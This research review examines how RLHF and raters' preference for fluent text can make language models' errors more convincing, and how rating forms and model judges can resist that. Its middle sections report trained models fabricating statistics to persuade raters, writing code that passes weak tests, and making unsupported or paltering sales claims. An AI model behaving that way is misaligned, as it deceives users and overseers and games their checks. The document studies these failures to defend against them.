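Repetition is weak evidence of a typicality bias, though, because the same objective can narrow a model's answers even without that bias (α = 0). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a small β turns slight differences in reward into very large differences in probability. With β at 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds by e^10, or about 22,000. Answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had relative to each other in the starting model, however long training goes on.

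Some of the narrowing also happens before preference data are used. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two related models that go through the same three stages of training. One lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, keeping 36% of the base model's diversity on a set of maths problems. The other lost most of its diversity in the later DPO stage, which uses preference data. A preference for typical text may contribute to the second result but can hardly explain the first, unless the developers chose the fine-tuning examples according to the same preference.

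### A likely falsehood against a less likely truth

The formula also applies to a question with one true answer and one false one. If the base model gives them probabilities p_true and p_false, and the true answer's advantage in merit is Δ, then after training

odds of the false answer = (p_false ÷ p_true)^γ × exp(−Δ ÷ β)

Suppose the false answer is a common misconception that the base model gives three times as often as the truth, with Δ at 0.5 and β at 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) With no typicality bias, the odds of the false answer are 3 × e^(−5), or about 0.02, so the trained model gives it 2% of the time. With α at 0.57, γ is 6.7 and the odds rise to 3^6.7 × e^(−5), or about 10.6, so the model gives the false answer 91% of the time. The two answers are equally common when α is about 0.36.

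The table shows the same example with other values of β. The base model gives the false answer 75% of the time.

| Typicality bias | β = 1 (little training pressure) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 65% | 2% | 0.01% |
| α = 0.2 | 69% | 15% | 1% |
| α = 0.57 | 77% | 91% | 97% |

More training pressure removes the falsehood in the first two rows but reinforces it in the last. The false answer gets the higher reward when α × ln(p_false ÷ p_true) is greater than Δ, which here means when α is above about 0.46. Below that value, training with biased raters still improves on the base model, so a developer who sees falsehoods becoming rarer during training can't conclude that the raters are unbiased.

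Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of this condition for any trait that raters might like, and apply it to agreement with a user's false belief. Training makes agreement more common when agreeing answers have a higher average of exp(r ÷ β) than correcting ones. Because of the exponential, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can affect this average more than the typical answers do. The change is small when the base model nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects, because this kind of training then has little variation to act on.

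The same logic applies when a developer generates several answers and keeps the top-scoring one. In the example above, if the reward model scores the false answer higher, keeping the top-scoring of four answers raises the false share from 75% to 99.6%, because a true answer is kept only if all four are true. If the reward model scores the true answer higher, the false share falls to 32%.

### Why 0.57 can't go straight into the formula

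Zhang and colleagues fitted α to per-token averages, so the HelpSteer figure in the example doesn't really belong in a formula for whole answers. They also fitted it to data on which answer scored higher on a rating scale, so the size of α relative to β depends on how a developer scales the reward.

If raters respond to the per-token average, the exponent for a 200-token answer is 1 + α ÷ (200 × β), which is 1.03 in the example instead of 6.7. The false answer then appears 2% of the time, as it would with unbiased raters, so training would do almost nothing to promote a single common error in a long answer.

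The bias could still have a large effect on wording. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), when raters choose between two answers, the trained model gives each one in proportion to its starting probability multiplied by its vote share raised to the power 1 ÷ β. If the base model gives two equally good answers equally often, 59% of raters prefer the smoother one, and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the smoother answer about 38 times as often as the other ((0.59 ÷ 0.41)^10 ≈ 38), or 97% of the time.

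The same reasoning about training applies to the four-version test in the previous section. In its invented results, a polished false answer beat a plain true one in 31% of comparisons. If a model started with equal odds of giving either and trained on those choices with β at 0.1, it would give the polished falsehood about 0.03% of the time. On hard questions, where raters could not tell which answer was true and the polished falsehood won 77% of comparisons, the model would give the falsehood almost every time. Training magnifies the majority's choice, so it greatly widens the gap between easy and hard questions.

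A real model can also write a polished true answer, which would beat both of these. Fluency and truth conflict mainly when the model can't produce the true answer, or when it can but the false version is easier to argue for.

These calculations assume that training reaches the exact optimum and that the reward model has learned the raters' choices perfectly. Real training stops earlier, and reward models make errors of their own.

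### When predictability is the whole reward

An experiment can isolate the effect of predictability by rewarding nothing else. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) rewarded models only for the log-probability that their starting versions assigned to the output. This is the formula above without r_true, so the target is π_ref^γ. They increased γ up to 4 and tested the models on competition maths and graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

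| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Trained on predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, maths | 73.1% | 75.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, science | 35.9% | 35.1% | 41.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, maths | 38.9% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, science | 29.1% | 29.4% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, maths | 39.0% | 63.1% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, science | 28.6% | 31.4% | collapsed |

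Sampling at low temperature also favours likely text, but one token at a time. It raised the Qwen base model's accuracy in maths by 24 points without any training. Training on predictability improved the Qwen chat model further but had little or no effect on Phi in science. Talwar and colleagues describe the gains as noisy and specific to certain models and tasks, which seems fair for differences of a few points.

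During training, the base model collapsed into giving answers too short to be useful. Each token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so shorter answers have higher totals. Human raters who respond to the average log-probability per token would not push a model towards such short answers.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, had already reported that sampling whole answers in proportion to a power of their probability nearly matched reinforcement learning on maths, without any training. Talwar and colleagues show that, at realistic computing budgets, this method doesn't reach its intended distribution and mostly keeps high-probability answers. The difference hardly matters to the concern about fluent falsehoods, because both papers find that favouring likely answers can make a model more accurate.

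This counts against the view that a preference for predictable text must make answers less accurate, but it fits the formula if the likely answers to these questions are usually right. Suppose a model faces only questions with two possible answers and gives the one it finds more likely 75% of the time. With γ at 4, it gives that answer 98.8% of the time. If that answer is right on 60% of the questions, average accuracy rises from 55% to about 60%. But on the other 40%, accuracy falls from 25% to about 1.2%, and sampling the model repeatedly would no longer reveal that it was unsure.

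An overall accuracy score doesn't show this, so an auditor should divide the questions by whether the starting model favoured the right answer, then measure each group before and after training. Talwar and colleagues' tests involve no human raters, so they isolate predictability but don't show whether the sharpened answers were more persuasive when wrong.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

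The best-known evidence on persuasion comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge answers from 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long on average, and argue for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them the passage and three minutes for each judgement. In the programming task, ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases they wrote. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model had written an answer.

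Each reading model was trained against either a general reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, or a task-specific one, trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages. The programming models were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that raters mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Rater error rate | False positive rate |
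|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. They did not seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

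The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question in the reading task had only one wrong option, so the model argued for the same wrong answer both times. The increase of about 24 points must therefore come from the model's arguments, not from a more plausible wrong answer.

Training changed the content of the arguments as well as their prose. The trained reading models fabricated evidence that looked relevant, such as invented statistics, while the earlier versions sometimes fabricated nonsense. The trained models also stuck to one position instead of starting with answer A and ending with answer B. A consistent argument is probably easier to follow, so fluency may have helped persuade readers, but an invented statistic would persuade many careful readers even in clumsy prose.

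In the programming results, the incorrect programs became harder to read after training, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so ease of reading does not seem to explain why raters accepted them. Raters could no longer find the faults by reading, so they relied on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests.

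### The repaired run

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (International Conference on Learning Representations blog track, 2026) that much of this result came from faults in the training setup. They had meant to build on the work, but became suspicious when their reproduction of the reading model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

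The training code cut each story off after about 480 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story, so it could judge the argument by little except how convincing it sounded. In the formula, Δ was close to zero, and whatever else raised the reward would determine what the trained model wrote.

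Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72% over training, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed near 50%.

They also cut the stories again while keeping their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so having the missing text accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning step also made a difference. This undercuts their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern.

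Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study after the repair, so nobody knows how often raters would accept the repaired model's wrong answers. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more persuasive when it is wrong. They also did not rerun the task-specific reward model, which had the same missing story, or the programming experiment. They found that the programming experiment's code cut about a third of the problem descriptions short and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense code that is hard to read.

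Jiaxin Wen, the first author of the original paper, replied that the reward model was deliberately not given the story, because real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes and judges in earlier debate experiments didn't have the full text either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in deciding whether an argument was correct, and that the original paper never mentioned the choice. Wen and colleagues also defend cutting the stories as a common practice in popular training software, but accept that the largest AI companies may have the computing power to avoid it.

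Wen's defence is reasonable for the reward model. Many raters judge claims they have no time to check, and at 250 words a minute the raters in this study could read only about a fifth of an average passage in the time they had. The defence is weaker for the model being trained. Limits on raters don't justify withholding the story from a model that has to answer questions about it, and without the story the model can improve its score only by arguing better.

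The criticism does not change the finding that raters accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models, but it weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF causes this. In the original paper, models trained directly on correctness misled raters far less often when they were wrong. Together with the repaired run, this suggests that RLHF produces persuasive errors mainly when the reward cannot distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. An auditor should check how much of the evidence the raters and the reward model had access to before attributing such errors to a preference for fluent text.

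### Satisfied users and misleading claims

A shopping experiment also rewarded a model for pleasing people who couldn't check its claims. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to satisfy customers in a simulated marketplace. The customer could see only each product's price, while the assistant had some or all of the specifications. The customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had it. Another model then classified the assistant's claims. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

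| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common, so before training the assistant's information supported 87.5 ÷ (87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8) = 73% of its positive claims. After training it supported 39%, while the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score rose to more than 80%.

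Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims matched those beliefs less closely after training. They conclude that training weakened the model's tendency to report the truth rather than its knowledge of the facts.

Liang and colleagues also had a model judge label four kinds of misleading language. After RLHF, all four became more common on the marketplace prompts: empty rhetoric rose by 39.8%, vague qualifiers ("weasel words") by 26.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements) by 57.8%. On two other sets of prompts, the increases were about 4% to 10%. People find these categories hard to apply, and human annotators agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. However, the model judge matched the majority of annotators in 70% to 90% of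 cases.

Empty rhetoric is the category closest to fluency, since the paper defines it as fluent, superficially persuasive text with little substance. On its own, it did not measurably harm customers. In a regression on how good their purchases turned out to be, its coefficient was slightly positive before and after training, but neither value differed reliably from zero. The coefficient for paltering went from −0.49 to −0.89, and the one for unverified claims stayed near −0.55. Customers lost out because the assistant left out drawbacks or made unsupported claims.

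The regression can't completely rule out an effect of fluency. It compares responses with and without each kind of language, and the trained model's responses may all have been fluent enough to make the unsupported claims more convincing. A simpler explanation is that the raters rated the advice highly because they didn't yet know it was bad. *RLHS* (2025), the source of these RLHF models, reports that people's satisfaction with such a model fell sharply once they learned how their purchases had turned out.

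### Separating fluency from other kinds of persuasion

None of these studies shows that using RLHF to train a model on a human preference for smooth wording makes it less truthful. Only Talwar and colleagues' experiment isolates predictability, and it used no raters. In the reading, programming and shopping studies, models became more persuasive by fabricating evidence, writing programs that pass weak tests, and making selective or unsupported claims. Shapira and colleagues analyze agreement, which raters might reward however plainly a model expresses it.

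A researcher could test that directly by building the preference into a reward with a known size. The questions would have an answer key, and the reward would be

reward = Δ × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + α × (average log-probability per token under the base model)

The researcher would train copies of one model that differ only in α, which would be set to zero, to about the HelpSteer value and to several times that value. They would need to report accuracy separately for questions where the base model favours the truth and questions where it favours a falsehood, because the formula predicts that accuracy falls first on the second group.

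Raters would then judge the wrong answers from every copy without knowing which copy produced each one. If they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers as α increased, predictability would be making errors more convincing. If accuracy fell but the false positive rate stayed the same, the preference would be producing more errors without making them harder to catch.

Setting Δ to zero on a random share of the questions would simulate raters who can't check some of what they read. The repaired run gives some reason to expect that a modest α would do harm only on those questions. If so, it would be better to improve raters' access to evidence than to try to reduce their preference for smooth prose.

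## Getting human raters to judge truth rather than ease

Someone designing a rating task can choose what to ask raters, how to instruct them and what evidence to show them. Psychologists have tested questions and instructions mostly on trivia, headlines and product claims, using repetition to make statements easier to process. Research on showing people sources and model-written critiques uses AI output and is closer to the raters' job, but there is less of it.

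### Asking about truth at the first reading

The easiest change is to ask raters whether a statement is true when they first read it. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, tested this in four experiments with 359 participants. People first rated a list of statements for either interest or truth, then rated the truth of a longer list that included the same statements. The false statements contained plausible errors, such as calling the leopard the fastest land animal. The last two experiments ended with a quiz to find out which of the correct facts each person knew.

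The table shows how much repetition raised the truth ratings of false statements in those two experiments, on a six-point scale.

| First task and delay before the second | Participant knew the fact | Participant did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Rated interest, no delay | +0.29 | +0.14 |
| Rated truth, no delay | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Rated interest, two days | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Rated truth, two days | −0.09 | +0.17 |

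All the increases were statistically significant (d from 0.34 to 0.49), but neither decrease was. Asking about truth removed the effect of repetition when people knew the right answer but made no difference when they didn't. Asking also seems to have made people use their knowledge. With no delay, people who had rated truth first gave falsehoods they could have recognised an average rating of 2.38, compared with 2.80 from people who had rated interest first. The averages for the other falsehoods were almost equal (3.94 and 4.01), so general suspicion doesn't explain the difference.

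Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found that asking people to judge whether statements are true at first reading can prevent the illusory-truth effect even when they have no relevant knowledge. The statements described products with invented brand names, so nobody could know whether they were true. In one experiment, 527 people only read 60 statements and later rated them as truer than new ones. In another, 519 people judged the truth of the statements at first reading, and their later ratings of old and new statements did not differ reliably (p = .175), although the sample was large enough to detect a small effect.

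Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remember their first verdict and rely on that instead of ease. Brashier and colleagues may have discouraged this by telling participants not to worry about matching their earlier ratings. Memory would also explain why the effect returned after a week in earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite. Bell and colleagues recruited the readers and the judges separately, so their comparison is weaker than one with random assignment.

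Remembering an earlier verdict can't protect a rater from a polished answer they are reading for the first time. The better evidence for that case comes from experiments on how easy print is to read. *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman, 2020) cites work in which stressing accuracy reduced the influence of print more than the influence of repetition. This is encouraging, but the readability of print is very different from prose style.

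The participants most like AI raters are the content moderators in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024). They worked for TaskUs, which reviews content for technology firms, and most were in India or the Philippines. In the first experiment, 199 moderators rated 48.5% of repeated COVID-19 headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of new ones, so their job had not made them immune to the effect of repetition.

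A second experiment with 239 moderators compared asking about interest first with asking about accuracy first. After rating interest, moderators rated repeated false headlines slightly more accurate than new ones (by 0.09 points). Asking about accuracy first lowered this effect by 0.15 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.28), enough to remove it. Lin and colleagues found similar reductions among 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. Several of the researchers worked for TaskUs, but the team had registered the experiments in advance.

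Other opening questions may give only part of this protection. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, Calvillo and Smelter (2020) compare two earlier studies of headlines. Repetition had less influence when people first said whether they would share each headline than when they first rated how funny it was. Calvillo and Smelter speculate that people use some of the same cues to judge truth and to decide what to share. A rating form that begins with "How helpful is this answer?" may therefore give less protection than one that begins with "Is this true?"

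Turning claims into questions may also help. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, showed people either statements or questions, such as "Are the largest lithium deposits in the world located in Bolivia?" In the first experiment, with 100 participants, the repetition effect was d = 0.87 for statements and a nonsignificant 0.24 for questions. Two larger experiments confirmed that questions greatly reduced the effect but did not remove it. Unlike Brashier and colleagues' accuracy question, the question format worked on facts most participants did not know.

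Paying for accuracy has worked less well. According to Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021), Brashier offered participants a $1 bonus for accuracy and found that the effect persisted, even with repeated reminders of the bonus.

### Warnings

Warning raters about the influence of ease might also help, but a line in the rater guidelines is unlikely to be enough. In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) explained the illusory truth effect to participants and asked them to prevent it. In the first experiment, this did not significantly reduce the effect. In the second, they added control questions and reminders to make sure participants had understood, and the warning reduced the effect without eliminating it.

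Jalbert and colleagues tested a simpler warning, that half of the claims were false, and varied when participants received it. The first two columns of figures come from one experiment with 282 people and a 20-minute delay. The last column pools all three experiments.

| Warning | New claims judged true | Repeated claims judged true | Pooled effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 78.5% | 1.42 |
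| Only before the final ratings | 45.9% | 80.4% | 1.55 |
| Before the first reading | 52.9% | 65.1% | 0.68 |

These values of d are much larger than those in the meta-analyses, partly because Jalbert and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of each person's difference between repeated and new claims. The percentages are easier to interpret. A warning before the first reading cut the increase from about 31 percentage points to 12, while a later warning did nothing. In another experiment, an early warning still halved the effect three to six days later.

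The warning made people less willing to accept repeated claims, both true and false, but it did not make them better at telling the two apart. For a developer collecting labels, that could mean fewer false approvals but more false rejections.

Ye and colleagues found even less benefit from warnings in their meta-analysis. The average effect was 0.34 in studies that warned participants before the first reading and 0.44 in those that did not, and the difference was not significant once they adjusted for other features of the studies. Jalbert and colleagues assigned warnings at random, so their result is better evidence of how a warning affects people who are only reading. Ye and colleagues suggest that a warning adds little when people already have to judge truth, as AI raters should.

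A warning about AI may also fail to make people more skeptical of individual answers. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spearing and colleagues in which warnings that AI makes mistakes reduced people's trust in the system but not their reliance on particular misleading articles.

Specific corrections have a larger effect. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, people who read a statement and were then told it was false later rated it as much less true than new statements (g = −1.12 for delayed feedback). Labels such as "disputed" had no reliable effect. The feedback estimate comes from only seven effect sizes, and the label estimate from five. Feedback also requires someone to know the answer already, so it would suit a project in which many answers repeat the same known error.

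The other items in a batch can also affect ratings. In *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, people found unknown statements more credible when they appeared among obviously true statements than among obviously false ones, whether or not the unknown statements were repeated. Rating projects often include obviously bad answers to catch careless raters. A project that compares two models should include the same proportion of these answers in each model's batches, or it may unfairly lower one model's ratings.

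### Showing raters what supports a claim

When Zhang and colleagues compared ratings of fluent fabrications and true summaries, they also tested whether displaying sources helps people tell the two apart. Each of the 81 participants read three short texts, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated each from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One text appeared alone, another with a "Made with AI" banner, and the third beside a panel with a count such as "5/5 claims verified" and the names of sources. The false texts matched the true ones in length and tone.

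| What participants saw | False text | True text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims and sources | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

For the text alone, the p-value of .43 implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.7 to +0.7 for the difference, so participants may have had a modest ability to tell true texts from false ones, or may have clearly preferred the false ones. The design also confounded truth with subject, because the false texts in this condition were about silk and matcha, while the true one was about quantum computing.

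The panel's effect is too large to dismiss as chance, though subject and truth were partly confounded there too. But the panel was always right, because the researchers set it by hand. They separately tested the software meant to produce such a panel on 200 AI answers, 41 of which a model judge classified as false. The software's score would rank a true answer above a false one about 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance. A score based only on supporting sources did slightly worse than chance, because the web has plenty of support for popular misconceptions.

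The gain of 4.15 points is therefore an upper limit, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Participants saw a count and some source names but had no passages to check. They would probably have trusted an incorrect panel too, and the display would then have replaced one shortcut with another.

Raters need to see the evidence itself, but not always all of it. People checking data that a model has extracted from documents can judge it about as well from retrieved passages as from the full text, and more quickly. But the search can miss a passage that contradicts the answer, so raters should be able to open the whole source.

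Raters also need time to read the source, and the raters in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment did not have that time. Project managers can estimate the time for each answer by allowing for reading the source plus a minute or two per claim, then adjust the estimate after watching a few raters work.

Giving raters more time may not help if they have no evidence to check claims against. Ye and colleagues found a somewhat larger repetition effect when people first saw each statement for more than five seconds, although this result depended on how the researchers filled in missing data. In *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect* (2024), people who did a distracting task, such as deciding whether a word had fewer than three vowels, were less affected by repetition than people who simply read. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The result suggests that careful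 reading can make a claim more believable if the reader isn't checking it.

### Separating what raters know from what they like

Raters who are asked only which answer is better may let style affect their view of the facts. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers marked irrelevant answers as less factual, so adding a separate correctness box on the same page may not be enough. It is safer to collect the correctness verdict and lock it before asking about style, or to have different people judge the two.

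The question about style also needs a clear meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Repeating questions won't reveal these differences, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. Asking "Is the answer easy to follow?" leaves less room for interpretation.

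Raters should be able to choose "cannot judge". Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers, which suggests that many people had been answering without a real opinion. In an invented example, raters have no way to check 40 of 100 false claims and accept 70% of those 40 because they read well. If raters must choose true or false, they mark 28 false claims as true. If they can choose "cannot judge", the project can send the 40 claims to someone who can check them. The project should pay raters the same for "cannot judge" as for a verdict, and track how often each rater uses it, because it is also an easy way to avoid work.

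Difficult claims should go to experts in the particular subject. Brashier and colleagues' results suggest that asking raters whether a claim is true helps most when they already know the relevant fact. A cardiologist may know the relevant fact about a heart drug but is an ordinary reader on a point of tax law. Experts need the source too, because they may fail to recall what they know while reading.

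Removing inconsistent raters is a less certain remedy. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the least consistent raters from a dataset on harmful requests, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings moved by 13.2 points out of 100. But without an answer key, we can't tell whether the new verdicts were better.

### Critiques written by a model

A model can also point out possible errors for the rater to check. In early work from 2022, people who were shown model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a commentary on that work, says that in some sense the clearest test would be whether critiques made human evaluation faster and more accurate. Counting the flaws people find is a less direct test, because some may be trivial or mistaken.

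In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs. The bug result is more useful here because a critique is itself fluent text written by a model, so people could prefer it because of the same bias it is supposed to correct.

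Newer results for raters are less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which people knew that a model was usually but not always right, and had various kinds of help in judging its answers. No kind of help gave an overall advantage. In the first study, however, showing arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong.

Those two findings can both be true. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model is right 80% of the time. An 8-point gain in accuracy in judging its wrong answers adds 1.6 points overall, and a 2-point loss on its right answers cancels that gain. The exchange would still be worthwhile for someone who mainly wants to catch errors.

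One-sided help is riskier, because when a model explains why the data it extracted are correct, people check faster but are less likely to notice its errors. A rater should therefore give a verdict before seeing any critique and cite evidence for any later change. If the project keeps both verdicts, it can count how many errors the critique corrected and how many it introduced.

A model can also do more of the searching. With a search engine, a model can check facts in AI-written sentences more accurately overall than a typical human rater. Asking it to find passages for and against each claim uses that ability while leaving the judgment to the rater.

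### A rating form for one factual answer

Suppose a user asks who first climbed Mount Everest, and a model replies:

*Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit on 29 May 1953, as members of a British expedition led by Eric Shipton. They had spent the night at about 8,500 metres, and stayed at the top for around 15 minutes.*

John Hunt led the 1953 Everest expedition. Eric Shipton is an easy name to give by mistake because he led an expedition there in 1951. The rater gets a short history of the 1953 climb and a notice that some of the claims may be false. The form shows the first three questions before the answer, so the rater reads each claim as a question, without the surrounding prose.

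| Question | Example entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Did Hillary and Tenzing reach the summit on 29 May 1953? | True (paragraph 1) |
| 2. Did Eric Shipton lead the expedition? | False (paragraph 2 names John Hunt) |
| 3. Did they spend the night before at about 8,500 metres? | Cannot judge (the source gives no height) |
| 4. Now read the answer. Does it make any other claim? | Yes, 15 minutes at the top; true (paragraph 3) |
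| 5. Are all the claims correct? | No, because of question 2 |
| 6. Now read the critique. Does the source support changing any entry? | No; the critique disputes the date, but paragraph 1 confirms it |
| 7. For a different rater: is the answer easy to follow? | Yes |

Question 4 is included because the person or model that splits the answer into claims may leave out the false one. The third claim goes to someone who knows the expedition's history. The project stores the answers to questions 5 and 7 as separate labels, so a developer can reward clear writing without also rewarding an answer for naming the wrong leader.

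The form takes much longer than choosing the better of two answers, and the evidence for its parts comes from separate experiments, many of them on trivia, so a project should test it first. The test should randomly assign raters to the old form or the new one and give them answers with known errors. If the old form's false positive rate is 40%, detecting a fall to 30% would take about 350 independent judgements of wrong answers on each form. The test should also include correct answers, in case the new form only makes raters stricter, and both plain and polished versions of each answer, to measure whether polish still affects the verdict.

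## Correcting model judges and reward models

The rating form for people gives them something to check before they read the prose. Developers can have a model judge do the same, and this is the most reliable correction when a test, a known answer or a source can show whether an answer is right. Otherwise, they have to rely on the judge's preferences and can only try to correct for them by adjusting its scores, changing its prompt, adding more judges or retraining the reward model.

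### Checking instead of judging

Code is the easiest case, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on how well it reads. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses the same approach to check model judges. Committees of models approve or reject database queries, and running the queries shows which approvals were right. But weak tests are a poor safeguard, as the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment showed. Developers should keep some tests hidden from the model they are training.

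For factual questions, a judge can compare each answer with a reference answer written in advance. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues tested this in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), using three collections of trivia and search questions. Human annotators decided whether each model's answer contained the reference answer, and the researchers measured how well various judges agreed with the annotators. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

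| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the last three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Text matching ignores style, but it rejects correct answers with a differently written date or an added middle initial. As a judge on Natural Questions, GPT-4 did even worse than text matching. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was drawing on its own knowledge instead of comparing the two answers. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725, but the same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse, so a prompt that improves one judge needs to be tested again before it is used with another.

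The annotators in this task decided only whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the text, so a reply could name the right person, add three invented facts about them and still pass. High agreement therefore does not mean that the judges caught every falsehood. Catching the invented facts requires checking each claim against a source. In tests by Gharsallah and colleagues, methods that split answers into claims were better than ordinary judges at ranking the answers by how much error they contained, although both had a correct answer to consult.

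Citations can't replace this check if the judge can't open them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared researchers with four open-weight judges on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. The researchers could read the cited papers, but the judges saw only the answers. When an answer's citations were one standard deviation more varied than its rival's, the researchers were 1.8 percentage points more likely to prefer it, and the judges were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely. The regression controlled for each answer's length and amount of unique content. The judges may have been detecting some real difference in quality, but they couldn't check whether the papers supported the claims.

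Many requests have no answer key. There are too many good wedding speeches and sensible plans for a career change to list, and a forecast may take years to check. But answers to these requests often contain some claims that a judge can verify. A developer can first discard answers with false claims, then let the judge choose among the rest by taste.

Suppose a judge prefers a polished false answer to a plain true one 31% of the time, as in the invented results for the four-version test. If a check first rejected 80% of false answers and 5% of true ones, the false answer would win about 7% of comparisons, and in another 4% neither answer would pass. This assumes that polish doesn't help false answers pass the check, an assumption that is more plausible for a program running tests than for a model reading sources.

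### Adjusting scores for length and style

When checking is impossible, a developer can estimate how much a feature such as length affects the judge and subtract that effect. The best-known example is a correction to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted this regression to its verdicts:

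P(model beats baseline) = logistic(M + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + I)

Here logistic(z) means 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). M is the difference in strength between the two models, and I accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. Tanh levels off, so making a very long answer even longer has little further effect. To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero for every instruction and average the resulting probabilities.

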